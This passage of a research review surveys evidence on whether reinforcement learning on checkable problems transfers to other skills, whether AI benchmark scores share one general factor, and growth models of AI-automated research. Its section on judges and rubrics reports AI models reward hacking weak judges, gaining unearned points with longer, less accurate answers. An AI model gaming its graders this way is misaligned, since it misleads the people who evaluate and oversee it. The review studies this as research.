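If the two gradients point the same way, practice at A also improves B. If they are at right angles, practice at A has no effect on B, and if they point in opposite directions, it makes B worse. Yang and colleagues found that the gradients for tables pointed partly the same way as those for simulation, science and logic. The gradients for mathematics and programming were weakly aligned with all the others, and sometimes opposed to them. They attribute this to models having already been trained on so much mathematics and code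 that more practice only refines a specialised skill.

Pretraining data also affects how much a subject gains from training on other subjects. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on six subjects and found that mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining data, improved readily with training on other subjects. Together, the two studies suggest that mathematics gains more from other subjects than they gain from it. This weakens the case for treating progress in mathematics as a sign of what RLVR on mathematics will do elsewhere.

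How a program scores answers also affects what carries over. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find counterexamples to false statements in algebra and analysis, then asked it about 347 true theorems. The original model recognised 27% of them as true. After imitating correct counterexamples, it recognised none, because it had learned to offer a counterexample to every statement. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward raised this to 65%, even though every training statement was false. When the program also gave partial credit for an object that met a theorem's conditions without breaking its conclusion, the model became just as good at finding counterexamples but recognised only 34% of the true theorems.

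### From checkable problems to conversation

All these tests have answers that a program can mark. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of transfer to open-ended problems. Yin and colleagues changed the problems and the reward separately, whereas earlier comparisons had changed both at once, so nobody could tell which made the difference. They started from Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and trained each version on 5,000 prompts.

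Some versions got their rewards from an automatic check of the final answer. Others got them from a reward model, a program trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which ones they will prefer. The reward model isn't given the correct answer. The table's figures are percentages, and another model scored the two conversation tests.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
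|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Practice at conversation improved mathematics almost as much as practice at mathematics did, but practice at mathematics improved conversation much less. On AlpacaEval it produced 45% of the gain that practice at conversation did, and on Arena-Hard 71%.

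Training on more checkable problems did not close the gap. Other researchers had trained a model on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, and it scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, about the same as the version trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. The asymmetry also appeared in a model twice the size. When Yin and colleagues replaced the judge with a different model, all the scores fell but their order stayed the same.

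The gap may arise partly because the automatic check scores only the final answer, so training doesn't reward a clear or helpful explanation. But replacing the check with a reward model made little difference as long as the prompts were mathematics problems, probably because correct solutions to a competition problem rarely differ much in quality. A model seems to need both practice on open-ended requests and a reward that depends on the quality of its responses.

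Learning to answer in the right format explains little of the gain in mathematics. The original model got only 1.8% of the MATH500 answers wrong because of their format, while its reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6% after RLVR. The trained versions also solved more AIME problems than the original, even when each model had 32 attempts at every problem. This is some evidence against a common suspicion that RLVR only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

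However, conversation is only a mildly open-ended problem. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test whether a judge rates a single reply highly, which can happen even when the reply is wrong. Choosing a research direction is different, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

### Agents and long tasks

Most important problems take many steps, so results for agents matter more than results for single answers. The agent results for small models are discouraging. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, each time in one of five simulated settings: a shopping website, a search engine, a household, a crafting game and a grid of rooms. Across the ten training runs, success rose by an average of 46 points in the setting where the model had trained and 3.4 points in the other four.

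Skill transferred very well within one setting. After the larger model practised only on easy shopping tasks, its success on hard ones rose from 17% to 78%. But practice in the grid of rooms cut its average score in the shop from 29% to 10%. These models seem to have learned more about how a particular setting works, including what they can do there and what the replies mean, than about how to plan.

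*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss in a model with 8 billion parameters. Training on household tasks raised its success rate on them from 26% to 73% but cut its success rate on shopping tasks from 34% to 15%. The model had only just learned to shop, in 20 training steps, so it may simply have forgotten a new skill. When the researchers added irrelevant details to the household scenes, such as the colour of a wall, success at shopping fell only to 24%. Training on a box-pushing puzzle preserved other abilities better than training on the household tasks, even though the household tasks were more realistic.

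Search agents have the same difficulty. Tencent trained a model only to search the web, and *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) reports that the model became better at searching and worse at mathematics, science and logic. To address this, Tencent added training on those subjects, with a separate expert model supervising each.

The best evidence for general habits comes from a much larger model. Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 programming tasks. An attempt that passed 3 of 12 tests of the new feature earned a reward of 0.25, but one that broke anything that already worked earned nothing. After training, the model improved on all six outside benchmarks. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing software, its score rose from 31% to 43%. On SWE-Marathon, which asks for complete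 systems that could take an expert up to 400 hours, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1, although none of its training tasks were nearly as long.

The researchers took tasks that the model solved only after training and compared its work on them before and after. The original model usually had the knowledge it needed but stopped too early. On one task it built almost the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model went through every requirement and looked for ways to show that its solution was wrong. When it had to write a decompression program and had no files to test it on, it first wrote a compressor to make some. Its training had included nothing about compression. The model had learned a way of working and applied it to an unfamiliar subject, as the first hypothesis predicts.

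This evidence calls for caution because Surge AI sells training data and so has a commercial interest in the results. The researchers also chose tasks on which the trained model had succeeded, where good habits were most likely to show up. The gain on SWE-Marathon is not statistically significant by itself, although the combined result of the tests is. All six tests are marked automatically, so the trained model may be better at checking whether a program meets a written specification, which would not help with problems for which nobody can write a specification.

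Mehta and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment of their own in which the training and test tasks differed more. Training a model on long office tasks, with no software engineering, raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing and extending real software, from 20.5% to 26.3%. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) reports a similar result with small models. Training a model to read a failed attempt at a mathematics problem and give advice for the next one also made its advice more useful in text games and in following instructions, which suggests that it had learned something about giving advice as well as about mathematics.

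Other developers of large models disagree about how far programming helps. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on programming and search alone did not improve scores on three tests of using other tools, but that practice on a wide range of artificial tasks did. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that practice on programming tasks carried over to other kinds of work. Its developers used around 120,000 such tasks, so the amount of practice may explain the difference, but the two companies also used different tests and starting models. When the MiMo developers combined several specialist models into one, its score rose from 89% to 94% in competition mathematics but fell from 90% to 86% in creative writing.

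Breadth of practice seems to matter a great deal. The worst losses came from training in a single setting, and training on varied tasks usually gave better results. This makes it more plausible that models will learn general habits if companies can afford to train them in thousands of different environments. Such broad training also makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that appears to generalise may have already practised that kind of problem.

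### What can replace the check

If practice on checkable problems carries over only partly, the obvious remedy is to practise on open-ended ones and find another source of rewards. Yin and colleagues used a reward model. In the usual design, it gives answers A and B scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, and learns from human choices by assuming that

$$\text{chance that people prefer A} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

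This is the formula behind Elo chess ratings with different units, so a reward model works rather like a rating system for answers. It can score anything that people can compare, but it learns only what they prefer. People who can't tell which of two medical answers is correct may prefer the one that sounds more confident.

Alternatively, an expert can write a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain, and a language model can judge which of them an answer includes. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give points for naming the warning signs and for telling the patient to call an ambulance. The model then answers several narrow questions instead of one vague one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which combining them with automatic checks did better than using either alone.

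All these substitutes make errors, and training makes the errors worse. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

The bias includes favouring long answers, flattery, and answers that declare themselves correct. Suppose a judge's errors vary as much as the quality of the answers, and independently of it, and the judge picks the highest-scoring of 500 answers. On average, half of that answer's lead in score over a typical one will be real and half will be error. This is still a useful way to choose an answer. Training on the judge's scores is riskier, because the model learns to write whatever raises the score, which researchers call reward hacking, and it is often easier to write a longer answer than a better one. Leo Gao and colleagues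 showed in 2023 that training against a reward model for too long makes answers worse by a more accurate measure, even while the reward model's scores keep rising, as recounted in *RubricArmor* (2026).

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how this happens. They trained a model of 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, with a cheap language model as judge, and had three much stronger models check the judge's decisions. The three unanimously rejected 39% of the trained model's newly gained points early in the medical training, and 65% by the end. Often the judge had accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or had given credit for a claim that the answer never made. Models of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the judge about as much.

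Using a stronger model as the judge solved only part of the problem. In medicine, the share of unearned points stayed at about 15% to 21% without growing. But when the three strong models compared complete answers, they chose the original model's answer on 78% of medical questions without the rubric and the trained model's answer on 86% with it.

The problem here was the rubrics themselves. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or other faults. The trained model's answers became more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. The strong models are also imperfect judges, although they agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

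Researchers have found several partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can't exploit the same criteria every time. This improved scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on one test and 7% on another. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge for agents that operate a computer. Letting the judge inspect the computer before deciding whether a task is finished raised its agreement with the correct verdict from 74% to 82%. The judge was still wrong almost one time in five, even though these tasks are much easier to judge than a business strategy.

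Another approach turns an open-ended task into a game with a definite result. In *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026), the software secretly makes one player a spy. All the players carry out a task, such as writing a summary, and then try to identify the spy. Because the software chose the spy, it can score their guesses without a human or a model as judge. Writing well may help a player win, but the model is learning to win the game, and a summary that fools the other players may not be a good summary.

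None of these methods easily produces a solver far better than its judge. A reward model can't learn to score a research plan highly for merits no human recognises, and an expert can't write a rubric for a discovery nobody has imagined. The judge can be less able than the solver, since people often recognise good solutions they could not have found. But a better solver will produce more excellent plans and more plans that only look excellent, and the judge must be able to tell them apart.

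### What small models can and cannot show

Most of these experiments trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest ones, on a few thousand problems. Small experiments can show that an effect exists and what causes it, because researchers can control what changes. Yin and colleagues could change the reward and nothing else, whereas a company releasing a new model changes many things at once and seldom publishes the details. Small experiments have already shown that RLVR doesn't always improve models generally, but sometimes improves them well outside the subject they were trained on.

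Experiments on small models can't show how large these effects are in the strongest models, and they could overstate or understate transfer. A small model that has never learned to answer questions properly may improve at everything once it learns to, which makes transfer look larger than it would be in a model that already answers well. But practice in a single setting may cause a small model to forget skills that a larger model, with more varied practice, would keep.

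Comparisons between model sizes give only limited evidence about much larger models. The asymmetry between mathematics and conversation was about the same at 4 and 8 billion parameters, and models exploited weak judges about as much at 7 billion parameters as at sizes up to 32 billion. But Kimi K2.7 Code is more than 30 times larger than the largest of these models, and no one has published the same controlled comparisons at that size.

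The strongest models seem to be much better at checkable problems than at others. The models that METR tested in November did far better at programming than at designing useful tests of AI systems. This fits the second hypothesis, but it also fits the first if general habits of reasoning can't make up for missing experience and judgement. A better test would be to train a large model with RLVR, keep all open-ended research out of its reinforcement learning, and have experts blindly compare its research plans from before and after RLVR. Only a few companies could afford this, and they have a commercial reason to include any training that might make their models more useful.

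## Is there one general ability behind AI test scores?

The AI models that do best in mathematics usually also do best in programming, science and office work. A single general ability may produce all these scores. If so, a model far better than people at mathematics should also be far better than them at most other things. But the scores could have other causes, in which case great skill in mathematics might not come with much skill in anything else.

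### How three tests give one factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a "general intelligence" contributed to performance on all of them. Researchers now apply the same method to AI models to look for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models across many tests.

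Suppose many models take three tests, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7. (A correlation of 1 means scores on one test predict scores on the other exactly, and 0 means they don't help predict the other at all.) If we rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, where variance measures how widely scores spread, the three tests have a total variance of 3.

The next step is to find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The tests are all alike here, so the weights are equal, and the variance of the sum is

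$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 6 \times 0.7}{3} = 2.4$$

The 6 appears because each of the three pairs counts twice. This weighted sum is the first component, and it accounts for 2.4 of the 3 units of variance, or 80%. The first component of three unrelated tests would still account for 33%, so researchers check that a component is larger than random scores would produce. Factor analysis, a closely related method, first sets aside the part of each test's variance that it shares with no other test, so percentages from the two methods are only roughly comparable.

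### Other ways to get the same 80%

Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age. Release date could have the same effect on models. Imagine a company where one team works only on translation and another only on chess, and nothing either team learns helps the other. Each new model is better at both, so across the company's models the two skills correlate. If release date accounts for a share $R_A^2$ of the variance in skill A and $R_B^2$ of the variance in skill B, and nothing else connects them, their correlation is

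$$\sqrt{R_A^2 \times R_B^2}$$

With 70% in each case, the correlation is 0.7. For three skills like this, the first component would explain 80% of the variance, as before, even though improving one skill would not improve the other two.

These numbers are realistic. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each of five well-known tests. Release date alone would therefore produce correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7 between the tests.

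The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test might instead draw on many small, independent skills and share many of them with other tests. If two tests each draw equally on 100 such skills and have 70 in common, their correlation is again 0.7. For a language model, the small skills might include following instructions and keeping track of a long text. Practice at mathematics would then help with other tasks only to the extent that it improved the shared skills. Krakauer distinguishes a general factor that merely summarises the scores from one that causes them, and the percentages establish only the first.

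### The evidence for one factor

Epoch AI has compared benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) in pairs, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order. It sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If mathematics and coding were separate abilities, the correlation between categories should be much lower than the correlation within them.

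However, some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates pushes correlations up. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to late 2025, and a 2019 model would score below a 2025 one on almost any test.

A larger sample gives a similar result. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. In people, according to Krakauer, the first component typically explains 40% to 60%. The higher figure doesn't mean models are more general than people, because psychologists usually compare people of similar age, whereas a table of models mixes several generations.

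Researchers can remove the date trend by predicting each model's score from its release date, then analysing how far the actual score falls above or below the prediction. When Krakauer did this for 19 models and five tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between tests remained positive, averaging 0.71. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a fall from 74.5% to 59.6% with twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model set to reason for longer. The size of that fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. In both analyses, models that did well for their release date on one test still tended to do so on the others.

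Model size may explain some of this remaining pattern. Companies release large and small models at about the same time, and the large ones are usually better at everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in model scores is mostly a stand-in for size. Zhu reports that adjusting Kearns's data for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

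Size is a different kind of explanation from release date, because making a model bigger improves many abilities at once. If a company builds a bigger model to get one that is better at chemistry, the model will be better at programming too. But this is no reason to think that training a model on theorems, without making it bigger, would make it better at chemistry.

The general factor also extends somewhat beyond problems with a simple right answer. Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that take many steps with tools, and they correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. Zhu hid each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Three factors explained 81%, but this small advantage disappeared under a different method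 of prediction.

Creative work shows a similar pattern. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers six areas of creativity, including storytelling, and one factor explained 81.5% of the variance across 83 models. A model that is good at one kind of creative task therefore tends to be good at the others. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability, so creativity is not just reasoning, and a model could be better at one than the other.

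### Signs of more than one ability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the first component leaves unexplained. That component accounted for only about half the variance in this more varied set of tests. The second component was barely larger than random scores would give. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents, such as by operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

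This pattern matches Anthropic's publicly known priorities at the time, which were mainly agents and programming. If a single ability determined every score, concentrating on programming should have improved mathematics just as much. The weakness in mathematics did not last, and by July 2026 a Claude model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture. Anthropic may have put more work into mathematics, or improvements elsewhere may have carried over, but the scores cannot show which.

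Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. That share fell to 80% for models released in the next six months and 64% for those released after that, when the first reasoning models arrived.

The last figure comes from only four models, too few to test for a second factor, as Krakauer acknowledges. The fall from 92% to 80% has slightly better support, with eight models in the first period and seven in the second. But it could have happened because the best models were close to full marks on some of these tests by late 2024. When nearly every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are largely due to luck and faulty questions, and luck on one test doesn't correlate with luck on another.

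Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from scores on five tests. Seven of the ten correlations between the leftovers are negative, and the average is −0.24. Krakauer concludes that models gain one ability partly at the expense of another, but the subtraction alone would produce this average. The five tests have almost equal weights in the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. Each model's leftovers then add up to roughly zero, so if one is high, the others must on average be low. When the leftovers for five tests are equally variable and add up to exactly zero, their average correlation must be −1/4, whether or not there is any trade-off.

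The clearest evidence against a single scale comes from comparing models with people. Educated people without the right training do no better than chance on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but nearly everyone can solve simple visual puzzles. Many models do well on GPQA Diamond but struggle with the puzzles. A single scale cannot account for this, because it would have to place the models both above and below the same people.

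In late August 2026, researchers tried to solve this by fitting a model with four abilities to the scores of AI systems and several groups of people. Its main equation is

$$\text{expected score} = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + a_3\theta_3 + a_4\theta_4 - b)}}$$

Here $\theta_1$ to $\theta_4$ are the four abilities of the person or AI system taking the test. The weights $a_1$ to $a_4$ measure how much the test depends on each ability, $b$ is the test's difficulty, and $c$ is the score expected from guessing. Because the equation adds the abilities, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a test required all the relevant abilities at once, but could not get its estimates to converge.

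The four abilities that emerged were abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and answering older kinds of question. The best AI systems were above every group of people on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. On abstract puzzles they were probably above the average person but below experts. As agents, they were roughly at the level of a skilled person without special expertise.

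These results depend heavily on assumptions, because only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test had a score. A typical test-taker had about six scores. Without assumptions, repeated runs found different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything, and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently and put the best AI systems below the average person on puzzles.

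The label "scientific knowledge" also overstates the ability on which AI did best. Every AI system since 2023, including those nobody would have trusted to run a research project, ranked above every group of people on this ability. The tests reward remembering facts from a whole field, while human experts usually know one part of it well.

### Easy for people, hard for models

Haznitrama and colleagues compared ten models, mostly from 2025, with small groups of people on tests that psychologists use. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which pattern is missing from a three-by-three grid. People got 81% right with pictures, but about 43% when letters and symbols replaced the pictures. GPT-5 got 54% on the text version, better than people did, and models in general did worse with pictures than with text.

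In another test, tokens are hidden in boxes, and the player has to find them all without reopening boxes that cannot contain one. People lost points mainly because they forgot their earlier moves, but the models made mistakes even with a complete list of theirs. When the researchers added a written description to the picture, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1, although the description contained no new information. GPT-5 had trouble reading the picture and using the information in it, rather than planning a search.

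Models' scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices barely correlated (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks, but their combined score on all the psychological tests correlated strongly with that average (0.86). A strong general factor can therefore coexist with an ability it barely predicts, and benchmarks that are mostly text will not reveal the exception. Only ten models took these tests, so both correlations are rough.

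Newer models still have trouble with pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows several mugs of coffee and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the same five models' average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across variants and repeated tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

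An error rate of 3% per step leaves only about a 5% chance of finishing 100 independent steps without a mistake. A robot that miscounts the bottles on a shelf may also have nothing like a proof checker to flag the error.

The exam cannot show how common these failures are in ordinary use, because its questions are a collection of known weak spots. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries and if a failure would look absurd to a person. *HumanSightBench* (2026) partly answers this objection. It established, independently of how models did, that people could solve its 2,876 visual questions, and models had consistent weaknesses there too.

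Similar gaps have been closing on text-based tests. SimpleBench has more than 200 trick questions about everyday situations, and nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. Claude Fable reached 81.9%, and SimpleBench's owners have since crossed out the claim on their site that everyday human reasoning "still surpasses" the best models.

### How fast the gaps close

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compares rates of progress in different fields using the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. For competition mathematics, programming and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

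A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind the other fields. If both kept growing at that rate, the gap would stay fiftyfold, but models would pass any fixed level of skill at computer use about two years after passing it in programming. Whether such a gap matters depends on whether a job needs a fixed level of skill or needs the weaker ability to keep up with the stronger one.

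Self-driving was improving more slowly. Tesla's system took about 20 months to double the distance it could go between failures. A field that doubles every four months improves 32-fold in that time, so self-driving was falling further behind.

These estimates are rough, partly because METR had no record of how long people took on many of the tests and had to estimate it. The apparent weakness at using a computer may also have had a fairly trivial cause, since the designers of one test traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR adds that benchmarks are usually cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train for, and that they hardly cover management or nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. AI may therefore be improving most slowly in fields that nobody measures.

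Scores changed much faster on *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test meant to measure learning. A player enters a series of small games without being told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number people needed, so a player who finishes every level with many wasted actions does badly. When the test appeared in March, people could solve every game, but the best models scored under 1%.

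The result depends heavily on the software that connects a model to the game. In July, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, but did badly on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software had not let the model keep its earlier reasoning. Sol's score tripled with settings that preserved this reasoning and condensed it when it grew too long. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

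| ARC-AGI-3 score | Standard software | OpenAI's software |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the standard score for September. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports both that score and the one from OpenAI's version, which lets the model remember its earlier reasoning. People can do the same, so OpenAI's version is arguably the fairer comparison. The perfect score in November again needed a special setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). On both the standard version and OpenAI's, a gap that looked fundamental in March had mostly closed by the autumn.

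This speed could mean that the models have become generally better at learning, or that companies practised on similar games after the test became famous. Results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series, partly support the second explanation. The winning score in its annual competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. According to Faisal, all the winning entries can run offline. Entrants design their systems for the contest, so a system can score highly on abstract puzzles without being good at everything else.

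### Beyond the range of the tests

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so anything that raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" one, companies have to improve each ability separately, and they do so because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both.

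The two worlds differ in what happens when a company greatly improves one ability. DeepMind's AlphaGo was far better than people at Go and could do nothing else. It doesn't appear in any of these tables because it cannot take a test written in English. The correlations therefore come only from models meant to be good at many things, and would be weaker if the tables included specialists.

Suppose mathematical ability has a correlation of 0.7 with skill at planning experiments, and a new model is ten standard deviations above average in mathematics. The usual statistical prediction is that it will be seven standard deviations above average at planning experiments. That might be reasonable if its developer made the whole model bigger and trained it on more of everything. If the developer only gave an existing model much more practice at theorems, the prediction has no basis, because few or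 none of the models in the data were made that way. Chalmers's argument requires that raising one ability raises the rest, but training experiments have found only partial transfer.

Most benchmarks also measure very little of the difference between models above about the level of a human expert, although they distinguish poor models from good ones below it. For example, a model that already gets full marks in a mathematics competition would score no higher if it could also prove the Riemann hypothesis. A correlation measured up to expert level might continue above it, but the scores can't show whether it does.

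Epoch AI suggests checking whether the models with the highest general scores also do best on an unusual test that no company has trained for. Outsiders would struggle to find such a test, because they don't know what companies trained their models on. Tests also get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias any collection of unusual tests.

Models can still become very general in the contingent world. A company with enough money can collect examples and practice problems for one field after another, and this continued spending would sustain the general factor. Up to the human level, the company can hire experts to demonstrate good work. Beyond that level, experts can no longer supply the examples, and open-ended problems have no automatic check to replace them. The correlations between test scores seen in today's models could therefore weaken just as the best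 models pass human ability.

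## When better problem solvers speed up their own improvement

A model could help build its successor and speed up AI research even if it never became good at developing drugs or negotiating treaties. Much of AI research consists of writing and testing programs, and a computer can check whether a new training method gets the same score with less computing. But research also gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger, and economists have a standard equation for comparing them.

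### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as a model of how research improves technology in general. For AI software it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The left side is the speed at which the software improves. $A$ is the software's efficiency, so if a company gets the same ability from half the computing power, $A$ doubles. $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\delta$ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

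The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$g = \delta \, \frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as $A$ rises. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate, and the company needs twice as many researchers to restore it. More generally, when effort and efficiency both grow steadily, each doubling of research effort brings $\lambda/\beta$ doublings of efficiency. This ratio is called the returns to research effort:

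$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

Economists can estimate $r$ without knowing $\lambda$ or $\beta$ separately. For example, if research effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every 8, $r$ is 1.5.

Now suppose that AI can do all of the research. More efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so $L = CA$, where $C$ is the amount of computing available. The growth rate becomes

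$$g = \delta \, C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

When efficiency doubles, so does the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$. With a fixed amount of computing, growth therefore speeds up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, that is, if $r$ is greater than 1. If $r$ is 1, growth stays exponential, and if $r$ is less than 1, growth slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

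If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4, then $r$ is 1.5, and each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. With the two values swapped, $r$ is 0.67, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. How quickly growth speeds up depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$, not on $r$. If $\lambda$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.2, $r$ is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before.

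Here $r$ always means $\lambda/\beta$, but Ord uses it for the exponent $1 + \lambda - \beta$, which is the power of $A$ in the original equation once AI supplies the labour. Both numbers are above 1 exactly when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, but they usually differ. In the first example, Ord's exponent is 1.2.

The leading AI companies could run far more automated researchers than the thousands of people they employ in research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used an average of 500,000 tokens on attempts that lasted up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million automated researchers (their range is 2 million to 200 million). The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert would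 cost no more to run than today's models, which may be optimistic.

### Doublings that take half as long each time

The speed explosion, in which programs design the computers they run on, is an extreme case of this equation. Ord credits an early version to a 1985 publication by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, so a singularity arrives at year 4. This corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which means that ideas never get harder to find and $r$ is infinite. Real chip research doesn't fit this assumption, since keeping up the doubling of transistors has taken more and more research.

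The example also assumes that a doubling can take as little time as you like. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because the designers have to wait for a factory.

| Time from the start | Speed with no floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3½ years | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3¾ years | 16 times | 16 times |
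| 4 years | infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | – | 512 times |
| 10 years | – | 537 million times |

The floor makes no difference for the first three and three-quarter years. After that, speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 every year, compared with about 1.4 a year at the start. Growth can therefore still be extremely fast after the singularity is removed from a model.

### How long each generation takes

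The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every improvement helped the researchers immediately. In practice, a company has to train a new model before anyone can use it. Ord calls the time needed to go once round this loop the generation time, and proves a theorem about it. Let $T_n$ be the length of the $n$th loop and $A_n$ the system's ability at the end of it. Ability goes to infinity by a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

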